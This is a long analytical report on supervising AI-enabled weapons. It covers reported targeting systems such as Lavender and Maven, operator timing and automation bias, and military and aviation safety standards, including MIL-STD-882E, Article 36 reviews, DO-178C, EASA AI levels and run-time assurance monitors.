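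In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said that Lavender marked people as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

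Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote without setting out the evidence in detail. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle the dispute, but neither side has published them.

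The two accounts differ on who failed. If officers had 20 seconds, they could do little more than confirm the system's output. If they had longer but their commanders told them to accept matches above a certain score, the main decision was the choice of that score. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an operator who obeys an order to trust a system too much is not showing automation bias. More training for that operator would not correct the order.

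The United States used AI extensively in its 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report, say that US Central Command relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. The system reportedly cut the time it took to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. NDTV adds that Anthropic's AI tools were used for operations in Iran.

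These reports show that AI sped up the work, but not how carefully people checked the results. When an American army corps used Maven earlier, a team of 20 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some of those staff presumably relayed information, which software can do without reducing human control. Others may have noticed mistakes, and the published figures do not show how many of the remaining staff do that job.

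One strike in Iran hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI, and the wide use of AI in the campaign is not evidence that AI selected the school. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent targeting errors, for instance by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a check would help an analyst who had overlooked a school if the map was correct and the analyst had time to review the warning.

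### What improves supervision

An operator who can't intervene in time needs more time or fewer decisions. In the earlier harbour example, the operator takes four seconds to examine a drone and the gun takes three to engage it. An operator supervising the gun in automatic mode could therefore fail to stop a wrong shot even with perfect judgement. Earlier detection would give the operator enough time, and so would a rule that the gun must wait before firing at anything unusual, but training would not.

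Location also affects the time available. Admiral Crowe noted that Aegis normally gives a crew extra time because its radar has such a long range. The Vincennes lost much of that advantage near a coastal airfield. A commander can therefore improve supervision by placing a weapon where it can detect targets from farther away, without changing its software.

Other tasks leave a crew less time for a decision than it nominally has. The Vincennes investigators found that the surface battle left the captain little opportunity to check what his team told him. The ship had also reorganised its command centre for the Gulf. The officer responsible for air defence had to report by radio on both the air and surface situations, which reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. The investigators recommended relieving him of the radio task. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one accident,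 and nobody tested whether the change would have led to a different decision.

There is stronger evidence that crews trained for the wrong situations than that they trained too little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew of the Vincennes had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced the pressure of a real battle. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had faded.

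Practice with false alarms would address the gap that the Tornado inquiry identified. The West Point results are consistent with education helping, but they don't separate its effect from that of other factors. Better training is also not easy to introduce. A decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still found that Patriot training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements.

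Better displays can help with both failures by saving time and making errors easier to notice. Crowe suggested separating vital information from the rest and showing on the Vincennes's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A display could also have warned the crew that a track number had changed. These remedies address what went wrong, but the inquiry did not measure their effect.

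Displays that show uncertainty have weaker support. The Patriot symbol showed the crew the computer's conclusion, but a more informative display might also have shown that the match was to a very broad profile and that one set of identification codes was missing. The closest experimental evidence is that West Point cadets responded to a statement about how much testing a system had undergone. That statement described the system in general, whereas a weapon's display would need to show how doubtful each identification was. An operator with seconds to decide might also ignore a percentage, or treat 95 per cent as certainty.

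Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust. Based on this finding, the harbour gun's operator could be asked to classify the camera image before seeing the software's label. This order would be similar to the one used in the aircraft experiments, but it would take longer, so it would suit an attack by a single slow drone better than a mass attack.

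More accurate systems still need such measures, and can be harder to supervise. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the harbour gun identify 500 drones correctly has good reason to trust the next label, and little practice at spotting a wrong one. Total errors may still fall because the machine makes fewer, but a navy could not count on the operator to catch the rest.

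A navy could measure how well operators exercise control by inserting false targets into realistic exercises without warning the crew. It should record when the operator noticed each target and pressed the stop control, and when it became too late to prevent the shot. An operator who presses too late needs more time, while one who never presses needs better information, training or instructions. The navy would need many exercises, because even if operators prevented the shot at all 30 of 30 false targets, their true failure rate could still be almost one in ten at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

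## What do defence safety and legal reviewers demand?

Before a weapon enters service, safety engineers look for ways it could cause unintended harm, lawyers judge whether armed forces could use it lawfully, and testers measure how it performs. None of these reviews generally requires a person to approve each shot. The main American safety standard gives some credit for such approval, but it gives none for the power to veto a shot where a mistake could kill.

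### How MIL-STD-882E works

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a method for finding and reducing the ways a system could cause a "mishap", meaning unintended death, injury or damage. For the harbour gun, hitting a ferry would be a mishap, but destroying an attack drone would not. The method does not cover whether the intended targets are legitimate.

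The 2012 edition appears to still be in force, with one amendment from September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that this amendment added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for projects to identify any requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon plan behind the amendment had called for safety reviews to include features such as a planned way to abort an attack after launch, but the changes Hales lists do not make any such feature compulsory.

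DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, and that the Air Force would prepare an edition F if the group recommended one and a senior council approved. The Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in safety rules dated 1 May.

Under the standard, engineers list a system's hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, reduce the risks and verify that the reductions work. An official with the necessary authority must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Harm to people, financial loss or environmental damage can each place a hazard in one of four severity categories. The table shows only harm to people and financial loss.

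| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | A burst hits a ferry |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | Falling debris costs a sailor a hand |
| Marginal | An injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million | The turning gun breaks a technician's finger |
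| Negligible | An injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | A technician bruises an elbow |

The scale puts one death and a hundred deaths in the same category, so it does not distinguish a gun that might kill one swimmer from one that might sink a full ferry, although commanders and lawyers would treat the two very differently.

Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million. A Catastrophic hazard is a High risk if the mishap is likely to happen at some point in the system's life, and a Serious risk if it is unlikely but possible. If the mishap is improbable, the hazard is a Medium risk, the lowest rating a Catastrophic hazard can get. Engineers may record a hazard as eliminated only if it can no longer occur, and training or warnings do not count as eliminating it.

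The standard also ranks remedies by effectiveness. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding features that interrupt an accident, and installing warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and projects should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

For the harbour gun, a metal stop that prevents the barrel from pointing at the ferry lane would rank above an alarm that sounds when a boat approaches. An order telling operators to watch for boats would rank lowest. Safety engineers thus distrust nominal supervision, as campaigners do, but they often prefer a physical barrier, while campaigners would want a better-informed person.

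### Grading the software

Engineers can often estimate how frequently a mechanical part will fail from the records of similar parts. The Department of Defense considers this impossible for software, which is usually written for one application and does not wear out as hardware does.

Testing alone cannot establish the rate of very rare errors. If a gun makes a fatal error in a fraction *p* of its engagements, the chance of *n* engagements without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below one in a million, a navy would need about three million engagements in a row without a fatal error. It could simulate that many, but the results would be evidence only about the simulated harbour.

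The standard therefore grades software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. Combining the severity with one of five control categories gives a "criticality index" from 1 to 5, and software rated 1 needs the most work.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
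| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned means of detecting an error and intervening in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
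| 4. Influential | Gives the operator safety-related information, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index sets a level of rigour, the minimum analysis and testing that the project must carry out:

- Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.
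- Index 2 requires the same work except for the analysis of the code.
- Index 3 requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing.
- Index 4 requires safety testing only.
- Index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software cannot affect safety.

The safety standard's category names differ in meaning from those in Directive 3000.09, so a contractor and a policy official could use the same word about the same weapon and mean different things. Under the directive, a gun that fires unless an operator objects is an autonomous weapon, but under the standard its software can be "semi-autonomous" because the operator has time to intervene.

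### The harbour gun in three modes

The most serious hazard from the harbour gun's firing software is a wrong shot that kills someone on a boat, which falls in the Catastrophic severity category. The standard does not discuss a gun like this one, so the classifications below are inferences from its wording.

| Mode | Control category | Index | What the classification assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun fires freely | Autonomous | 1 | Nothing independent can stop a wrong shot in time |
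| The gun fires unless vetoed | Semi-autonomous | 1 | The operator has time to recognise the error and stop the gun |
| The operator approves each shot | Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | Independent safeguards cover each hazard |

Software that can kill therefore needs the full set of analyses whether or not an operator can veto each shot. A veto lowers the index only for Critical hazards, where the worst outcome is an injury such as the loss of a hand. If the gun allowed three seconds for a veto and the operator needed four to examine each drone, even the "semi-autonomous" label would overstate the operator's control.

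If an operator approves each shot, the project may skip the analysis of the code, provided the safeguards are independent. An operator who sees only the classifier's label has no separate way to notice that it is wrong, much like the Patriot crew that saw a Tornado displayed as a missile. A cautious engineer would then treat the approval mode as semi-autonomous too, which would require the full analysis. A live camera view or a separate radar check for boats would help.

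The standard's definitions do not require a "control entity", its term for whatever intervenes or completes a command, to be a person. An independent electronic lock that blocks fire when a boat is below could therefore put an otherwise freely firing gun in the semi-autonomous category, even with nobody at the console. The lock may be good safety engineering, but it would not satisfy Sharkey or anyone else who wants a person to judge each attack.

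A veto can still lower the estimate of the remaining risk, which engineers make after examining the software as thoroughly as its level of rigour requires. If trials show that operators reliably stop wrong shots, the engineers can count that when they rate the probability of a mishap. The stop control then becomes safety-critical itself, because people could die if it failed.

Adding modes doesn't reduce what reviewers demand either. The Department of Defense requires engineers to assess each hazard across all of a system's modes. If the harbour gun uses the same firing code in all three modes, that code needs the full analysis, even if the operator approves every shot on most nights.

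Machine learning makes the demand for code analysis harder to meet. The standard's definition of software includes data, so it appears to cover the numerical weights that a neural network learns in training. Engineers can read the program that runs the network, but reading the weights will not usually show them why the network misclassifies a gull as a drone. They could instead use a small conventional program with fixed limits to control the final permission to fire, and analyse that program line by line. It would still depend on sensors, which can fail to detect a swimmer.

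AI coding tools create a separate problem because they may also write the conventional code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that an instruction in force since 8 September classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and the developers remain accountable for it. The safety standard, however, does not require human control over the gun's shots.

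### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Accepting a higher risk requires a more senior official. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the manager of a weapon programme can accept Low and Medium risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, must accept Serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition must accept High ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of matching seniority from the forces that will use the weapon must also agree.

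If engineers rate a fatal error over the harbour gun's lifetime as "unlikely, but possible", the risk is Serious and goes to the executive officer, but if they rate it as improbable, the programme manager can sign alone. A project team that is behind schedule therefore has an incentive to argue for the lower probability, and the evidence about such rare events will seldom be strong enough to settle the argument.

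If a project leaves out any of the analysis required for an index of 1, the programme manager must record the software's contribution as a High risk. The manager can then either pay for the missing work or ask a sufficiently senior official to accept the risk, so a weapon can be accepted without the full analysis. The services may also approve tailored versions of the tables.

Officials may have to decide whether to accept a weapon's risks several times during its life. They may accept one risk for a trial on a closed range and a different one for use in a busy port, and they must decide again if accidents or user reports show that a known hazard is worse than they thought. The navy's representative speaks for the gun's crew in these decisions, but nobody represents the ferry passengers who also bear the risk.

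### Britain's safety case

Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 relies less on tables. It sets safety objectives and lets contractors choose and justify how to meet them. The main product is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. Under British practice, those responsible are also expected to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

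In a safety case for the harbour gun, engineers might claim that the gun will not endanger boats when it is in supervised automatic mode. They would support this with narrower claims: that the radar detects every boat above a certain size, that an interlock blocks fire when a boat is below, and that the operator can stop the gun if the interlock fails. Each claim would need evidence, such as trial results. The engineers would also have to answer objections, such as that the radar misses swimmers and small canoes.

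Unlike the American criticality index, this approach can give credit for an operator's veto, but only as much as the evidence supports. If operators stopped all 30 wrong shots in exercises, for example, that would support only the claim that they stop about nine in ten. If the navy moved the gun to a busier port, the engineers would have to revisit the argument, because they made it for the original harbour.

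The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that those who prepared the case had missed the key dangers, largely because they assumed the aircraft was already safe. A criticality table is cruder but harder to evade by argument, because lethal software must undergo the same analysis however confident its developers are.

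### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on each state, not on manufacturers, so a navy that buys the harbour gun abroad needs a review by its own government, even if the exporting country has done one. The protocol does not set a procedure for the review or require states to publish the results.

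Reviewers usually consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, so a reviewer would examine how the harbour gun behaves over ordinary boat traffic but would not reject it merely because a reckless officer might leave it on during a regatta.

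Lawyers can assess a shell largely from its design and from firings on a range. A learning system requires more evidence, and the reviewer depends on engineers to supply it. For the harbour gun, a careful reviewer would want to know:

- which objects, weather and enemy tricks the test data included, and how closely they resemble the harbour where the gun will operate
- how many of the gun's shots would hit civilian drones or boats, as well as how often its classifier is right
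- what the gun does when it meets something unlike its training data
- whether operators can understand its limits and stop it in time
- whether the classifier can change after approval, and who controls the changes.

The law sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer has to make a judgement, and approval can be conditional. A reviewer could approve the gun for use against drones over closed water and exclude its use near boats. The legal review would then help to set the operating envelope.

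Updates cause the most difficulty. A change that significantly affects what a weapon does should lead to a new review, but states have not agreed on what counts as significant. Retraining the gun's classifier might count, but adding a new map to its display would not. If the gun kept learning in service, it could soon behave differently from the weapon the navy's lawyers reviewed.

Freezing the software between reviews would solve the legal problem but slow the response to new enemy drones. A government could instead approve certain kinds of change in advance, if each new version passes a standard set of tests. That set would regularly need new tests, or developers would gradually fit the classifier to the old ones.

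Few states are known to carry out such reviews regularly. Published counts have generally found a standing procedure in about 20 states or fewer, although the protocol has more than 170 parties. Others may review weapons case by case without announcing it. Several governments argue in the treaty talks that existing law is enough. The low number weakens that argument, which depends largely on states reviewing their own weapons properly.

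The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974 under its own policy. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it. The new 10-day target for reviews of counter-drone weapons may give lawyers enough time to study a good test report, but not to commission a missing trial.

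### Testing weapons that contain AI

Developmental testers look for faults in a system while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on this testing for autonomous systems. Operational testers later check whether the system works for ordinary military users in realistic conditions. The department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) sets procedures for this stage for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

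Much of the manual is about data. Developers may use three sets of examples, one to train a model, another to tune it and a third to check the result. The testers keep a fourth, independent set that shares no examples with the others and that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar or misleading inputs. For the harbour gun, it might contain foggy images from another port and drones painted to look like birds. Without it, a classifier could score well by learning peculiarities of the developers' pictures.

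The manual requires test plans to include three measures of a model's performance. Accuracy is the share of its classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that it detects. The classifier in the earlier harbour gun example had 99 per cent accuracy and recall but only about 50 per cent precision, so a report that gave only its accuracy would not show that about half its alarms were false.

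Testers must also assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected performance limits, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. This assessment comes closer to testing human control than anything in MIL-STD-882E. However, the manual sets no pass mark, so two test teams could see the same slow reaction to a false alarm and reach different conclusions.

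Testing continues after fielding, so a programme needs a plan for monitoring the system and criteria for when it must be retested. Test organisations must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data, disengage a system that behaves badly and return to an earlier version. The manual also warns that training a model repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. If the navy retrained the harbour gun's classifier, even on the same data, it could not assume that last year's test results still applied.

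The manual's most important gap is in newer kinds of AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department will extend the manual to cover these when test methods for them mature. The manual already covers the harbour gun's image classifier. A drone swarm that had learned its tactics by trial and error in simulation would still need operational testing under the general rules, but testers would have no specific procedures for the swarm's hardest problems.

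### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The armed services run most operational tests themselves. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee this testing independently, after scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E also decides whether a project may depart from the AI testing manual.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), he wrote that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

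The order left 30 civilian posts, but sources disagree about how many there were before. The figures by department in the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 before the cut. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, there were almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with two or three before the cut, depending on which starting figure is right.

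GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's case. But it also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". This finding covers weapons in general, but a shortage of expertise is a particular problem for AI because testers must judge whether a data set resembles a battlefield.

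In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) in August, members of the congressional armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. Citing GAO, they added that staff had lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months, and that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route were on the oversight list. GAO had also heard concerns that the services might use such routes to avoid operational testing. Many autonomous weapons are likely to be bought quickly, so this gap in oversight could matter more for them than the shorter list.

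The letter also complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Outsiders have few other ways to learn how well a weapon and its crew perform. The public knows about the weaknesses in Patriot training partly because DOT&E published its findings.

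## What do aerospace certifiers demand?

Aerospace certifiers demand more evidence about a system when its failure could do more harm. For the most dangerous failures, testing cannot supply enough evidence, so certifiers also examine how engineers developed the software. That examination works badly for software that learns from data. One alternative is to pair the learned software with a simple, verified monitor. Some fighter aircraft already carry a similar safeguard that can take control from the pilot.

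### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Engineers designing an airliner ask what would happen if each of its functions failed. They place each result, known as a failure condition, in one of five classes. The class determines how often the failure may occur and, in most designs, how thoroughly they must develop the software involved, on a scale from A to E. The scale comes from DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept.

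| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
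| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The billion-hour target comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

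At Level A, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the harbour gun fires only if the drone is hostile, no boat is below and the officer's permission is still valid. Four tests would be enough. In one, all three conditions hold and the gun fires. In the other three, only one condition fails, a different one each time, and the gun does not fire.

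Like MIL-STD-882E, DO-178C treats disciplined development as grounds for confidence in software whose failure rate nobody can measure. It does not claim that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### Why testing cannot prove the target

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. As with the harbour gun's rare fatal errors, we set this chance to 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence, which gives *t* ≈ 3/λ. Showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. If one failure occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

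Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a failure rate ten times lower than the airliner target. With 10,000 copies on test, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

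The hours also count only if the tests resemble future use. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires the inputs in testing and in future use to have an identical distribution, because software with a perfect record can fail on one unfamiliar input. The paper describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Enemies routinely jam GPS, so peacetime flying hours are weaker evidence for a military aircraft than for an airliner.

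Redundant software would still need an impractical number of hours of testing, because testers would have to rule out rare failures shared by several versions of a program. Suppose three teams each wrote a version, and the aircraft followed the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Learned software probably has the same weakness, since three classifiers trained on the same photographs might all mistake the same gull for a drone.

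### Why learned software fits badly

The DO-178C method depends on engineers writing a requirement and then writing code to meet it. A reviewer can then question any line of code that has no requirement behind it. The harbour gun's classifier might have the requirement "recognise attack drones", but nobody can break that down into a requirement for each of the million numbers the classifier learned in training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that the behaviour of such software may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

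The usual code tests also show little about a classifier's accuracy. Processing a few pictures executes nearly every line of the program that runs a neural network, so the classifier could pass the tests for Level A code and still confuse gulls with drones.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which moves much of the examination from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on new data. Engineers would have to show that the harbour classifier's training pictures cover local conditions such as fog and, as in the Pentagon's operational tests, that the classifier works on new pictures.

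This evidence is useful but weaker than a traced requirement, because engineers can check the pictures only for conditions that somebody has thought of, such as fog.

### The new rules and their status

Regulators and standards bodies are working on three main sets of documents for learned software in aircraft. None appears to give manufacturers a complete, settled route to approval yet.

| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
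|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on AI that assists or works with people | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and more kinds of AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond by September |
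| ARP6983/ED-324 | An industry standard for developing and certifying products that use machine learning | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Principles and plans for AI safety | Published in July 2024, apparently with no later version |

EASA has made the most progress. The agency has already applied its guidance to certification projects through "special conditions", which are requirements written for a feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. Its November 2025 rule proposal would turn much of the guidance into formal specifications. It covers AI that assists or cooperates with people, but not the most independent systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

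In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance. It extends the guidance to operations with no person present and to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that developers use to train software for air combat.

A joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is writing the standard ARP6983/ED-324. The committee began work in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzed why engineers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due at the end of December. Even after publication, manufacturers will need regulators to accept it as a way of meeting the rules.

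America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is at an earlier stage. Its roadmap acknowledges that aviation lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The FAA intends to proceed in small steps, build on existing approval processes and treat AI as a tool, not a human. Treating AI as a tool makes responsibility simpler to assign, because a manufacturer or an operator must answer for a tool. But a final report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

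### How EASA grades human authority

EASA divides AI into levels according to how much authority a person keeps. These levels resemble the automation scales described earlier, but EASA also uses them to decide what evidence to request. Level 0, below them, covers automation that processes information without influencing decisions.

The table applies the levels to the harbour gun only as an illustration, since EASA does not certify weapons. Each level also requires the evidence listed for the levels before it. EASA's Level 3 guidance is still a proposal, and the evidence in the last two rows is inferred from the questions it advises regulators to ask.

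| Level | What the AI does | Authority the person keeps | The harbour gun at this level | Main evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | It outlines objects on the camera image | The data are suitable, and the model performs well under its stated conditions |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | It recommends one drone as a target | Users get explanations that help them judge each suggestion |
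| 2A | Carries out tasks as a person directs | Full | It aims and fires at drones the operator selects | The person can direct, monitor and override it |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal and takes some decisions | Partial | It selects drones while the operator supervises | Person and machine share an understanding of the situation and can resolve disagreements |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person at a distance when necessary | Limited | It fires by itself but calls the duty officer about anything unusual | Alerts arrive early enough for that person to understand the problem and step in |
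| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | It fires with nobody on duty | The system can detect and handle the problems a person would otherwise have dealt with |

Ryan describes a cockpit system that fits Level 1B. It organises information for the crew, compares their options and points out uncertainty. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions.

At every level, certifiers have to consider the consequences of an error as well as the person's authority. A Level 1 assistant could contribute to a catastrophic crash if pilots believed a false altitude it gave them, while a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance records might do little harm.

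EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. At Level 3A, for instance, the duty officer's role would be unrealistic if the alert arrived three seconds before the gun fired. The Patriot and Vincennes cases show why certifiers should ask for evidence about the person as well as the machine.

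### How run-time assurance works

Engineers who cannot verify a complex program can limit what it is able to do, an approach called run-time assurance. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the American standards body ASTM, presents this as an alternative to proving during design that the program is safe. The standard's 2017 edition applied only to unmanned aircraft.

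Suppose a neural network steers a survey drone that must stay out of the airspace around an airport. Run-time assurance would work as follows:

1. Engineers define the boundary that the drone must not cross and design a simple recovery manoeuvre, such as a steep turn away from the airport.
2. In flight, the neural network proposes a command.
3. A separate safety monitor checks the drone's position and speed, using sensors that the engineers trust. It predicts whether the recovery manoeuvre would still work if the drone obeyed the command.
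4. If it would, a switch passes the command to the controls.
5. If not, the switch ignores the neural network and starts the recovery manoeuvre.
6. When the drone is safely clear of the boundary, the neural network may resume control, or the design may leave that decision to a person.

The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches the boundary. At 40 metres per second, a drone banked at 45 degrees travels about 163 metres forward while it turns through a right angle. A one-second delay adds 40 metres. The recovery must begin at least 203 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and errors in the measured position.

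ASTM specifies that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. The neural network doesn't have to, so certifiers can concentrate on a few hundred or a few thousand lines of ordinary code. They can also allow frequent updates to the network, as long as the updates don't invalidate the assumptions behind the monitor.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that the learned part may still behave unexpectedly but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. The architecture can do so only for dangers the engineers have defined and the sensors can detect. The recovery must also be safe, since a drone that turns away from the airport could turn towards another aircraft. If the monitor is too cautious, it will keep interrupting useful flying, and operators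 will want to turn it off.

### When an F-16 overrules its pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies much the same idea to a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

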